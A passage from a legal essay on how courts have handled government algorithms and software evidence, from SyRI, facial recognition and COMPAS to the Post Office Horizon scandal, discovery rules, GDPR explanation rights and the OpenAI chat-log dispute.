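The litigation did not deter other states from using such tools. Upturn's *Calculated Need* reports that every state now uses automated decisions about who is eligible for care at home. In 2025, Nebraska adopted a tool from interRAI, the research coalition that had licensed RUGs to Arkansas. Nearly 600 disabled people had their funding levels cut, while another 717 gained access to home and community services, according to the Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed*. Critics then said they had found seven errors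 in the state's calculations, some of them typos made in copying a chart. They said such an error could give one person nearly $68,000 that they did not need and deprive another of the same amount (News From The States).

### SyRI and the secret risk model

European courts can consider whether a system's benefits justify its effects on people, a question Griffen did not have to answer. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. A government may intrude on these only if the intrusion has a proper basis in law, serves a legitimate aim such as the country's economic wellbeing, and is "necessary in a democratic society." The last condition includes proportionality, which means that what the intrusion achieves must justify it.

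The Hague District Court (2020) applied Article 8 to SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, which the Dutch government used to look for benefit and tax fraud. Public bodies pooled their files on the residents of an area, and software compared the files with a risk model. The model gave points for each indicator of possible fraud, and more for rarer indicators. Anyone who scored above a cut-off became a potential hit, and the government could file a risk report on them after an analyst's review. It could keep the report for two years and tell the police or prosecutors about it if they asked, but it had no duty to tell the person concerned.

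Several civil society groups and two individuals sued, and a trade union federation joined the suit. The court declared the individuals' claims inadmissible and decided the case on the claims of four organizations. An American federal court might well have dismissed those organizations' claims for lack of standing.

Both sides agreed that SyRI intruded on private life, so the judges first asked how serious the intrusion was. The groups described a dragnet that used deep learning, a kind of AI that finds patterns in data by itself. The government said that SyRI was a "simple decision tree" that compared existing facts. The court could not tell whether the government was right, because the government would not disclose the model or the indicators, even to the judges, for fear that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges called this refusal "a deliberate choice." They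 accepted the government's word that it was not using deep learning at the time, but noted that the legislation would allow it to start.

The court did not decide whether the legislation was clear enough to be a proper basis in law, since it had decided that SyRI failed in any case. The government won on the question of purpose. It put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and nobody disputed these figures. The groups objected that SyRI projects had produced no results, but the judges replied that a government does not have to prove beforehand that a measure will work.

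The judges weighed this purpose against the intrusion and ruled against the government. The government said that it had validated the risk model and verified the indicators, but it gave the court no way to check. The subject of a risk report could hardly defend themselves against it, and people without a report could not find out whether the government had handled their data correctly. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and the judges saw a risk that the software would link fraud with poverty or an immigrant background, though they did not find that it had. They objected that nobody outside the government could establish whether the safeguards against this were good enough. The analyst's review did not resolve the objection because the government kept the review method secret too.

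The amount of data also counted against SyRI. The legislation listed 17 categories, so broad that the judges struggled to think of personal data outside them. Each public body judged for itself whether a project needed its files, and no independent body assessed the full combination of files in advance.

Secrecy hurt the Dutch government's case more than the Houston school district's because Article 8 requires the government to justify the intrusion, and the Dutch government had withheld evidence that might have done so. In Houston, the teachers had to show that they could not check their scores. The Dutch judges still left room for some secrecy, writing that SyRI had neither insight into the model nor "further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight." An independent inspector with full access might therefore have made a partly secret system lawful.

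The court ruled that the two provisions SyRI was based on did not bind the organizations or the people whose interests they represented. It refused to make the government disclose the risk models or destroy the data it had collected, and it left in place a more general provision that lets public bodies share data to fight fraud. The government announced in April 2020 that it would not appeal, according to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comite voor Mensenrechten et al v Netherlands*. Dutch judges had earlier been less demanding in what became the childcare benefits scandal, where they backed the tax authority for years.

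### Facial recognition in South Wales

Six months after the SyRI ruling, an English court reached a different view of proportionality. South Wales Police had been testing live facial recognition, which scans the faces of people passing a camera and compares them with a watchlist. The software deletes faces that don't match and alerts an officer to those that do, and the officer decides whether to act. The force used it about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned 500,000 faces, according to the Court of Appeal's summary of the ruling, *Bridges v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras twice, in the centre of Cardiff and at a defence exhibition. He was not on a watchlist, and no officer spoke to him. He lost in the High Court in 2019 but won his appeal on three of five grounds.

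Bridges's main success was on whether police use of facial recognition had a basis in law. In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal accepted that a more intrusive measure needs more precise rules. Facial recognition needed clearer rules than an ordinary photograph because it was new and automated, used sensitive data, and captured many people in whom the police had no interest. A police force's own policy can count as "law" for this purpose if the force publishes it, so Parliament did not have to write the rules.

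The force's policies left open who could go on a watchlist and where officers could use the cameras. Besides suspects and vulnerable people, a watchlist could include "other persons where intelligence is required," which in effect meant anyone who interested the police. When the judges asked about locations, the force's lawyer pointed to a document that described past deployments at every type of event, from concerts to indoor arenas, but did not limit where the cameras could be used in future.

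Having found no adequate basis in law, the court did not need to consider proportionality. It did so anyway because both sides had argued the point. British judges divide the test into four questions:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Is the measure rationally connected to that aim?
3. Could the authority have used something less intrusive without unacceptably compromising the aim?
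4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the interests of the community?

Bridges disputed only the fourth. The police had made two arrests at the first deployment, and at the second they had spotted a man who had made a bomb threat against the same event a year earlier. The intrusion on Bridges was that software had processed his face and discarded the data almost immediately. His lawyer argued that the court should also count everyone else the police had scanned. The judges refused, partly because Bridges had complained only about his own treatment. They added that a negligible impact does not count for more because it affects many people, since the balance is not a matter of "simple multiplication."

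That reasoning makes mass surveillance easy to defend. If each scan counts as almost nothing and their effects are never added together, a system that covers a whole city is no harder to justify than one that covers a single street. The American *Mathews* test can have the same weakness. But the Court of Appeal said that in a challenge to a general policy or a statute, it may be right to weigh the effect on everyone. The Dutch groups brought that kind of challenge, which helps to explain why they won on proportionality and Bridges did not.

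Bridges also won on the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to consider whether a policy might have a discriminatory effect. The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex. The court saw no clear evidence of bias, but Bridges did not need any, because the duty was to investigate. This makes the equality duty useful to plaintiffs who cannot examine the software. He won a third ground, on the force's data protection assessment, which was deficient because it assumed that the police were complying with Article 8. The remaining ground, about another data protection document, failed because both deployments came before the relevant law took effect.

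The court issued a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully, and both sides agreed that no other remedy was necessary. It did not forbid the police to use facial recognition, and the judges said it was not their job to design the new policies.

### Facial recognition in London

British police continued to use the technology under rewritten rules. It had been a pilot project in South Wales, but by 2024 London's Metropolitan Police had a standing policy that covered its use at crime hotspots as well as major events. In February 2024, Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, walked past the cameras near London Bridge. The software matched him with a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped him, asked him to prove who he was, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints.

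Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's September 2024 policy in *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026). They argued, as Bridges had, that it left too much to individual officers, but the High Court ruled against them on 21 April 2026. Unlike the South Wales policy, the new policy set criteria for who could be on the watchlist and where the cameras could be used. It allowed them only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in protective security operations, or where specific intelligence suggested that a wanted person would be present. Senior officers had to authorize each deployment and assess whether it was proportionate.

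Thompson and Carlo replied that these rules still let the police cover large parts of London, especially busy areas. They objected that officers could choose crime hotspots partly from "operational experience." The judges read that phrase to mean the force's accumulated knowledge, which it had to use alongside crime data, rather than one officer's hunch. The judges also rejected the argument that the technology had become materially more intrusive since Bridges's case. The court refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the policy covered and how well the cameras worked, because its task was to decide whether the policy was lawful. It excluded or gave no weight to much of Carlo's own evidence because it considered that she was acting as an advocate.

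Thompson might have had a better argument on proportionality than Bridges did. The police had stopped and threatened him, so the effect on him was clearly not negligible, and he was challenging a general policy. But he and Carlo did not argue proportionality, and they brought no claim under the equality duty. The court described the risk of racial discrimination as "no more than faintly asserted," according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the case's narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The judges did not decide whether scanning crowds at this scale is proportionate, or whether the Metropolitan Police have done enough to check for bias. Carlo said that she and Thompson planned to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's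 *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*.

### What a government can do after it loses

A government that loses because it skipped a procedure can go back and follow it. Arkansas could have adopted the same formula after announcing it and reading the comments. When officials asked a committee of state legislators to approve the new rule in December 2015, they did not mention the algorithm. Proper notice would still have given the legislators and people like Ledgerwood a chance to object before anyone lost care. An agency is in a harder position if no statute permits the system at all, because it then has to persuade the legislature to pass one.

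If the rules are too vague, the government has to redesign them but doesn't have to change the software. South Wales Police needed to specify more clearly whom they were looking for and where, and the London policy shows that a force can do this and continue scanning. Clearer rules constrain officers, but they also make the next lawsuit harder to win, because a court that finds the rules clear enough will not consider whether they are wise.

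A loss on proportionality can be harder to fix. The Dutch government would have had to reveal how SyRI identified suspects or let an independent body check its methods, and probably use less data as well. It chose not to appeal, but it could still try again with a more open system, because the judges had accepted that fighting fraud was a pressing need and that risk profiles are not unlawful in themselves. A government would have to abandon a technology for good only if a court ruled that no safeguards could justify the intrusion, and neither the Dutch nor the British judges ruled that.

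A frontier developer would face challenges on these grounds mainly through its government customers. If it replaced the model that a welfare office used to set care hours, people's hours might change without any new rule, much as they did in Arkansas, and a court would have to decide whether the office should have given notice of the update. Proportionality could be an even greater difficulty, because a large language model has no list of indicators like the one the Dutch government could have shown the judges. An office that used such a model to look for fraud would have to rely on other safeguards, such as independent tests of whom the model flags and how often it is wrong.

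## Cases in which courts accepted the computer's output

The plaintiffs who successfully challenged government software in Idaho, Houston and Arkansas had the support of the ACLU, a teachers' union or a determined legal aid lawyer, and many were easy to sympathize with. Most people harmed by faulty software lack these advantages. Some never learn that software was involved, some cannot find a lawyer, and some who face criminal charges plead guilty to avoid a longer sentence.

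A list of court victories suffers from selection bias, because the cases on it differ systematically from those that never got that far. Suppose that 100 public bodies use faulty systems, and that the people affected manage to sue ten of them and win seven times. Anyone who read only the judgments would think that courts catch 70% of faulty systems, when they had caught 7%. Nobody knows the real figures. Famous failures are also a biased sample, since a wrongful conviction is recognized as wrongful only after somebody exposes it. Cases from Wisconsin, Britain and the Netherlands cannot show how often courts accept output they should have questioned, but they help explain why it happens.

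### A secret risk score in Wisconsin

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely someone is to commit another crime. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) records that Loomis was rated high risk on all three COMPAS scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant for deciding whether someone went to prison or for how long. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway, and the judge mentioned them when he ruled out probation. Loomis's sentences added up to six years in prison and five under supervision.

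Loomis argued that using the score had violated due process. He could not check whether it was accurate because Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret. He also argued that he had a right to a sentence based on his own case, but the score described how a group of people like him had behaved. Finally, he objected that COMPAS took account of his sex.

The justices unanimously upheld the sentence. They pointed out that the report listed 21 questions and answers, such as how many times police had arrested Loomis, and that he could have corrected any mistakes. He could also have argued that other facts showed the score was wrong. Loomis could therefore check the information that went into the program, but not how the program used it. A year later, Judge Smith thought that a similar inability to check a program's calculations might have denied Houston's teachers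 due process.

The research the justices cited was contradictory. A New York study had found COMPAS satisfactory. A 2007 study for California's prisons had found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there, but a 2010 study had found it reliable. Nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population. In Florida, journalists at ProPublica had found that it was far more likely to wrongly rate Black defendants than white defendants as high risk. Northpointe disputed this finding. The justices wrote that they were in no position to judge the science.

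Later research suggests that such tools have some predictive power but make many mistakes. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review in which six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.7 means that if you picked one person who reoffended and one who did not, the tool would rate the reoffender as riskier about 70% of the time.

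The two sides could not agree on how COMPAS used a defendant's sex, because the method was secret. The justices nevertheless held that taking sex into account made the scores more accurate. They accepted that relying on group data might violate due process if the score had determined the sentence, but they held that it had not. The trial judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. That is weak evidence, because he said it after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and people are poor judges of what influenced them.

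The court did limit how judges could use COMPAS. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing a score must also carry five written warnings:

- Northpointe keeps the method secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
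- Some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and it needs constant monitoring.
- Northpointe developed it for prison and probation officials, not for sentencing.

The judge who sentenced Loomis had not known of these cautions. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the Supreme Court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem." The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and received few answers. They had also refused to let Northpointe file a brief, although they cited its handbook for users.

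### Whether the warnings work

Christopher Slobogin, a law professor, praised the ruling's detailed analysis but doubted that judges could follow it. He told ProPublica that, other things being equal, a high score would still make a minimum sentence much less likely.

*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience. The participants considered fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended. According to Max Planck Law's summary, the warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions. Plainer wording made no difference, and neither did telling participants how inaccurate the predictions were. Participants followed the advice less when the researchers added feedback, rewards for correct answers and strong graphical warnings,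 but they were then more likely to reject advice that was closer to the truth.

These were lay people deciding on bail. Judges might respond differently, and the evidence on them is mixed. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider research that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that judges in Pennsylvania told a researcher they ignored the state's tool because it wasn't particularly helpful. Campaigners had already persuaded the state to stop showing judges the actual risk scores.

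Judges therefore don't automatically follow a program's output. The Wisconsin Supreme Court showed the more serious deference in Loomis's case, because it let sentencing judges consider a risk score whose calculation neither they nor the defendant could examine.

### The Post Office's accounting software

In Britain, courts convicted people of crimes on evidence from faulty software. Self-employed subpostmasters run most of the country's post offices, and from the late 1990s they kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system built by Fujitsu. When Horizon recorded more cash than a branch held, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster and often brought the prosecution itself. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015. In the previous 11 years there had been only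 90 convictions, most of them after Horizon was first used in 1996.

Lee Castleton had no lawyer when the Post Office sued him over a shortfall of about £26,000. He lost in 2007, and the judge ordered him to pay the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000. Seema Misra had a lawyer and a computer expert, but the expert could not get the records he needed to find a fault. At her trial, a Fujitsu engineer vouched for the Post Office's computer system. A jury convicted her of theft in 2010, and she went to prison while pregnant.

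English law presumes that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence otherwise, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected its output. Parliament repealed that section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews English law. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, argued that the presumption had in effect reversed the burden of proof in some criminal cases, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

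Sources disagree about how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. The website Post Office Scandal reports that, to its author's knowledge, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. The Ministry of Justice blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, according to the New Law Journal. The presumption and these failures could both have contributed. A presumption can matter without anyone mentioning it, because the prosecution can put the accounts before the jury and wait for the defendant to find a fault. Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of the evidence of faults. Their failure to hand it over would have done less damage if the Post Office had first had to prove that Horizon worked.

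*Bates v Post Office* combined about 550 claims in one civil case. This allowed the judge, Peter Fraser, to examine Horizon itself instead of deciding whether one subpostmaster had stolen from one branch. He had evidence from experts on both sides and Fujitsu's own log of known errors. In December 2019, he ruled that bugs had repeatedly caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing.

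Partway through the litigation, the Post Office had tried to have Fraser removed for bias. He refused to step down, and a senior judge, Sir Peter Coulson, refused the Post Office permission to appeal. *Coulson persuaded not to speak out over Post Office slur* (Rose, 2026) reports a later suggestion that Coulson had backed Fraser because they were friends.

Reform of the presumption has been slow. The government asked for views in January 2025. In February 2026, Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69, and in March she proposed a different scheme requiring courts to be satisfied that disputed computer evidence was reliable. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, said he had the impression that the minister preferred changing the rules of criminal procedure to passing a statute. He added that France, Germany and India had stricter requirements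 and that their criminal courts continued to function. Chakrabarti withdrew both proposals, which left the presumption in place.

There is a reasonable case for caution, because prosecutors rely on digital evidence in many trials, including rape trials, and having to prove that every phone worked would delay those trials. The ministry has raised the possibility of treating ordinary text messages differently from software-generated evidence. Fraser himself has said that there is no simple replacement for the current rules, according to Computer Weekly.

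### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of many working parents' childcare costs in advance and can reclaim the money if they cannot account for it. Under the tax authority's reading of the childcare statute, a parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share of the costs could lose the entire allowance. *Driemaal is geen scheepsrecht* (Van de Beeten and Van de Beeten, 2021) calls this an all-or-nothing approach. For example, if a year's childcare cost €10,000, the state paid €9,000, and the parent could prove payment of only €600 of the remaining €1,000, she would have to repay all €9,000.

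Software was less central here than in the other two scandals. The tax authority used a risk model to select applications for closer checks, but the parents' appeals were mostly about missing paperwork and what the statute required. The judges deferred to the tax authority's reading of the law, and the model helped determine which families that reading harmed.

Final appeals in these cases went to a division of the Raad van State (Council of State), the highest general administrative court. It upheld the tax authority's approach for years. In October 2019 it ruled that the authority had to give more weight to the consequences for parents, a change that affected hundreds of other pending cases, according to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher. Parliament had not rewritten the statute in the meantime, so the judges could have adopted the more lenient reading earlier.

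After a parliamentary inquiry criticized the administrative courts in December 2020, the division examined its own record in *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken*, which the Raad van State published in November 2021. According to a letter published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the division concluded that it could and should have abandoned the strict approach sooner. The judges wrote that they had struggled with the problem for too long and taken half measures, and they apologized to the parents.

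They also concluded that judges should be more critical of whether an agency's information is correct and complete, according to Advocatie's *Raad van State biedt excuses aan voor te strenge lijn in toeslagenaffaire*. When one side is much weaker than the other, judges should help the weaker side, partly by actively investigating the facts.

### Whether courts correct themselves

In the courts' favour, a judge exposed Horizon's faults and the Dutch division reversed its own approach, but both corrections came late. *Bates* came twenty years after the main run of Horizon convictions began, and the claimants needed outside investors to pay for it. They settled for £57.75 million shortly before Fraser's ruling on the software, and most of the money went on legal and funding costs.

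The Court of Appeal then quashed 39 of the convictions in April 2021, but reviewing them individually was so slow that Parliament overturned hundreds at once in May 2024. Some cases are still unresolved. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support, and Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that the department's review was making slow progress.

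One reason for the delay is that judges saw the cases one at a time. A court trying a single subpostmaster could plausibly conclude that she had taken the missing money. But the total number of convictions had risen from about eight a year to more than fifty, and a fault in the new software was a much more likely explanation than a sudden crime wave among subpostmasters. The Post Office was in the best position to notice this, but it was also the prosecutor. Appeals did not solve the problem, because an appeal normally concerns the same person and the same evidence.

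The Dutch division had less excuse, since many of the parents' cases came before it. Its judges could see the pattern and had the authority to act on it. But when a court has decided many cases one way, changing course means admitting that it may have wronged everyone who lost before.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court left more room for correction by telling officials to update the warnings as new research appeared, so a good study of COMPAS could change what sentencing judges read. But someone has to do that research, and the court did not require Northpointe to disclose its method to anyone. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017.

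### A frontier developer's own safety evaluations

A frontier developer accused of selling a dangerous model would probably cite its own safety evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it behaves. The developer chooses and runs these tests and decides which results to publish. A judge who relied on the developer's published report would be in much the same position as the Wisconsin justices, who learned how COMPAS worked partly from Northpointe's handbook.

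An ordinary trial would give a plaintiff suing an AI developer some protection that Loomis lacked. Wisconsin's rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing, so the justices did not have to decide whether COMPAS would pass the *Daubert* test, which many American courts use to exclude expert evidence based on unreliable methods. At trial, a developer's expert would usually have to pass such a test and could be cross-examined. At a preliminary injunction hearing, however, American judges can consider evidence that would be inadmissible at trial. A judge asked to halt a model's development before it causes harm might therefore rely on the developer's evaluations before anyone has tested them thoroughly.

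The plaintiff normally has the burden of proof in a civil case, so the developer would not need a presumption that its computers work. If the evidence about a model's safety is inconclusive, the developer wins. Plaintiffs with similar injuries could pool their cases, as the subpostmasters did, and look for a pattern in the model's behaviour. People who fear a future catastrophe have no past injuries to compare, so their case would depend much more on the tests.

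The Dutch judges' advice to investigate actively is harder to follow in American courts, which mostly leave the parties to gather the evidence. But a federal judge can appoint an independent expert, who could ask whether the developer tested the same version of the model that it sells, which results it left out, and whether anyone outside the company has reproduced the results it reported.

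## Discovery: what courts can make an organisation reveal

An expert could answer those questions only with access to the developer's records. In the United States, plaintiffs get such records mainly through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Discovery gives a private person some of the powers of a regulator or prosecutor, though she is often not allowed to show anyone else what she finds.

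### How discovery works

If Ruth's claim against the frontier developer had survived, her lawyers could ask under the federal rules for anything relevant to her claim or the company's defence, as long as it is not privileged and the request is proportional to the needs of the case. A court judges proportionality by considering how much is at stake, which side has the information, what each side can afford, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. Ruth would probably get the developer's tests of how its model handles medical questions, but she would not get every conversation anyone has had with the model, because sorting them would cost far more than her claim is worth.

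Her lawyers could send the company written questions, which it would have to answer under oath, and ask to inspect or test its software. They could also take depositions, in which a witness answers questions under oath before trial, normally for no more than seven hours. If they did not know which engineer to question, they could list their topics and require the company to choose and prepare someone to speak for it. They could subpoena outsiders too, such as a firm that had tested the model.

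If the company refuses a request, a judge can order it to comply. If it disobeys the order, the judge can sanction it by making it pay the other side's costs, barring it from using certain evidence, treating a disputed fact as proven or, in extreme cases, ruling against it altogether. But if the company loses electronic data without meaning to deprive its opponent of it, the judge may do no more than is necessary to cure the harm.

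Many plaintiffs never reach discovery. Federal judges often pause it while they consider a motion to dismiss, partly because the Supreme Court warned in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that the cost of discovery can push defendants to settle weak cases. This is a serious problem for a plaintiff who suspects that a model is dangerous but can't prove it, because she needs specific facts to defeat the motion and the developer has them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Technology Design on Trial* reports that suits against technology companies increasingly survive this stage, but that it is still unclear what lawyers should then ask for.

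Most other countries give plaintiffs much less access to evidence. English courts usually make each side disclose documents that help or hurt either side's case, but lawyers do not normally question the other side's witnesses before trial. A German court can order a party to produce a document, but generally only one that somebody has already identified, which rules out a search for documents the plaintiff merely suspects exist. A person with a case abroad can ask a US federal court to order a company in its district to provide evidence, which is useful because many frontier developers are in California. The EU has moved slightly towards the American approach. Under its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, a court can order a company to disclose evidence once the plaintiff has made a plausible case, and can presume the product was defective if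 the company refuses.

### The trade secret objection

AI companies often object that their code, training data or test methods are trade secrets. American law does not give trade secrets absolute protection in discovery. The company normally has to show that the information is secret and that disclosure would do harm, and the plaintiff then has to show that she needs it. If she does, the judge usually orders disclosure under a protective order, which may restrict documents to lawyers and outside experts. Under such an order, experts often have to review source code on a computer with no internet connection and can print only a few pages.

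*Access to Algorithms* (Bloch-Wehba, 2020) reviewed legal challenges to software used by American governments. Agencies frequently claimed that the software was proprietary, but in case after case the plaintiffs obtained key information about how it worked, as the families in Idaho did. In Houston, however, the judge thought it better to overturn the policy than to expose the vendor's secret. Courts do not have that alternative against a frontier developer, which has no constitutional duty to explain itself, so a plaintiff who cannot see the developer's evidence may lose.

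A court can later lift a protective order. Bloch-Wehba represented ProPublica in *United States v. Johnson*, which involved a DNA-analysis program written by New York City's crime laboratory. The defence had obtained the source code under a protective order. In October 2017 the judge lifted the order, and ProPublica published the code.

Bloch-Wehba's main proposal was to rely less on people who have suffered harm, since they are often poor, and more on public records laws such as the Freedom of Information Act, which let anyone request a government body's files. Other scholars objected that disclosure achieves little because most of the people a system affects cannot understand source code. A more basic difficulty for frontier AI is that these laws do not cover a private company's own files. The Freedom of Information Act also exempts trade secrets that a company has given to a federal agency.

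### The right to an explanation in Europe

People in the EU can get some information without American-style discovery. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. It also entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved." The EU's Court of Justice has strengthened this right in two cases about credit scores.

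In *SCHUFA* (2023), a lender turned down a woman in Germany after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a negative assessment of her. When she asked how it had reached her score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The judges ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the lender would owe her an explanation it did not have, while the agency that had it would owe her nothing. The same reasoning could apply to an AI company that scores people for its customers. A developer that only supplies a general-purpose model could more easily argue that the customer makes the decisions.

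In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The judges held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn the personal data into that result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because most people could not follow either. It might be enough to say how different data would have changed the result, for example that the customer would have passed with two fewer missed payments.

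Dun & Bradstreet had claimed trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The judges held that EU law does not allow such a general rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An American judge makes a similar choice when deciding on a protective order, but the plaintiff's lawyers usually see the material, whereas in Europe the authority or court may be the only outsider to see it.

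These rights cost little to use, but they cover only one person's data and one decision. They would not reveal a frontier developer's test results or emails, and someone who fears a future model has no decision to ask about. They may also work poorly for language models. A bank can rerun a model with different data to see what changes, but a language model may give different answers even when the data stays the same.

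### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

American discovery can make a frontier developer reveal much more, as it did in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers later brought similar cases. The publishers wanted to show how much of their journalism OpenAI had used to train its models and how often ChatGPT repeated it to users. The best evidence of repetition was in OpenAI's logs of users' conversations. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang has handled most of the discovery disputes, and Judge Sidney Stein reviews her rulings when a party objects.

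OpenAI was deleting some of these logs, including chats that users had chosen to delete. In May 2025, Wang ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted." According to Law360, OpenAI had not told her whether it had taken steps to preserve the data, or whether it could. The order affected many people who had nothing to do with the case, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the publishers' demand "an inappropriate request that sets a bad precedent." Stein upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

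OpenAI's general duty to keep deleted chats ended that autumn. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI no longer forced to save deleted chats*, the publishers could still access the chats OpenAI had already saved, and OpenAI kept saving deleted chats from users whose domains the publishers had flagged.

Meanwhile, the publishers had asked OpenAI for 120 million conversations, and the two sides agreed on 20 million after OpenAI objected to the cost. OpenAI drew the sample at random from conversations held between December 2022 and November 2024, leaving out business customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). It then refused to produce the whole sample and offered to search it and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing details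 that identified users.

OpenAI told its users that the publishers would gain access to millions of conversations unrelated to the case. In a letter to Wang, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence. The concern was reasonable, since people tell chatbots intimate things and a conversation can identify someone without naming them. But OpenAI's alternative would have let the defendant decide what counted as evidence, and it would have hidden how common copying was. For example, 2,000 conversations that reproduce an article would be 10% of a sample of 20,000 but only 0.01% of 20 million.

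OpenAI (2025) asked Stein to overturn the order and a second order giving the same logs to authors suing in a related class action. He refused on 5 January 2026. He wrote that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the logs' relevance, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. She had relied on the limited size of the sample, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order. Stein also took into account that users had given their chats to OpenAI voluntarily, according to The National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026).

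By then OpenAI had produced the sample, but it had used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand for each conversation. Wang called this "mind boggling" and said the data was unusable. OpenAI supplied a less redacted version a week later. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs, from before it began filtering out copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

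The publishers also wanted to know what OpenAI had already found in its own searches. OpenAI chose an engineer, Vincent Monaco, to testify on its behalf. Wang found him badly underprepared at his first deposition and in April 2026 ordered three and a half more hours of questioning, according to a news report that Currier reposted. In July, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked for sanctions. They say Monaco's answers showed that OpenAI had been able to search its training data and logs for their articles all along. They also say it already had 78 million conversations without identifying details while it was telling the court that a large sample would be a burden. They accuse it of deleting billions of conversations after The Times sued, and of continuing to do so after Wang's preservation order. They want the court to treat it as established that ChatGPT reproduced their work substantially and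 systematically.

OpenAI replied that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and make an "end run around proving their case," according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says the company complied with the order to produce the logs. The publishers' account is one side's accusation, though Wang herself had already criticized OpenAI's witness and its redactions.

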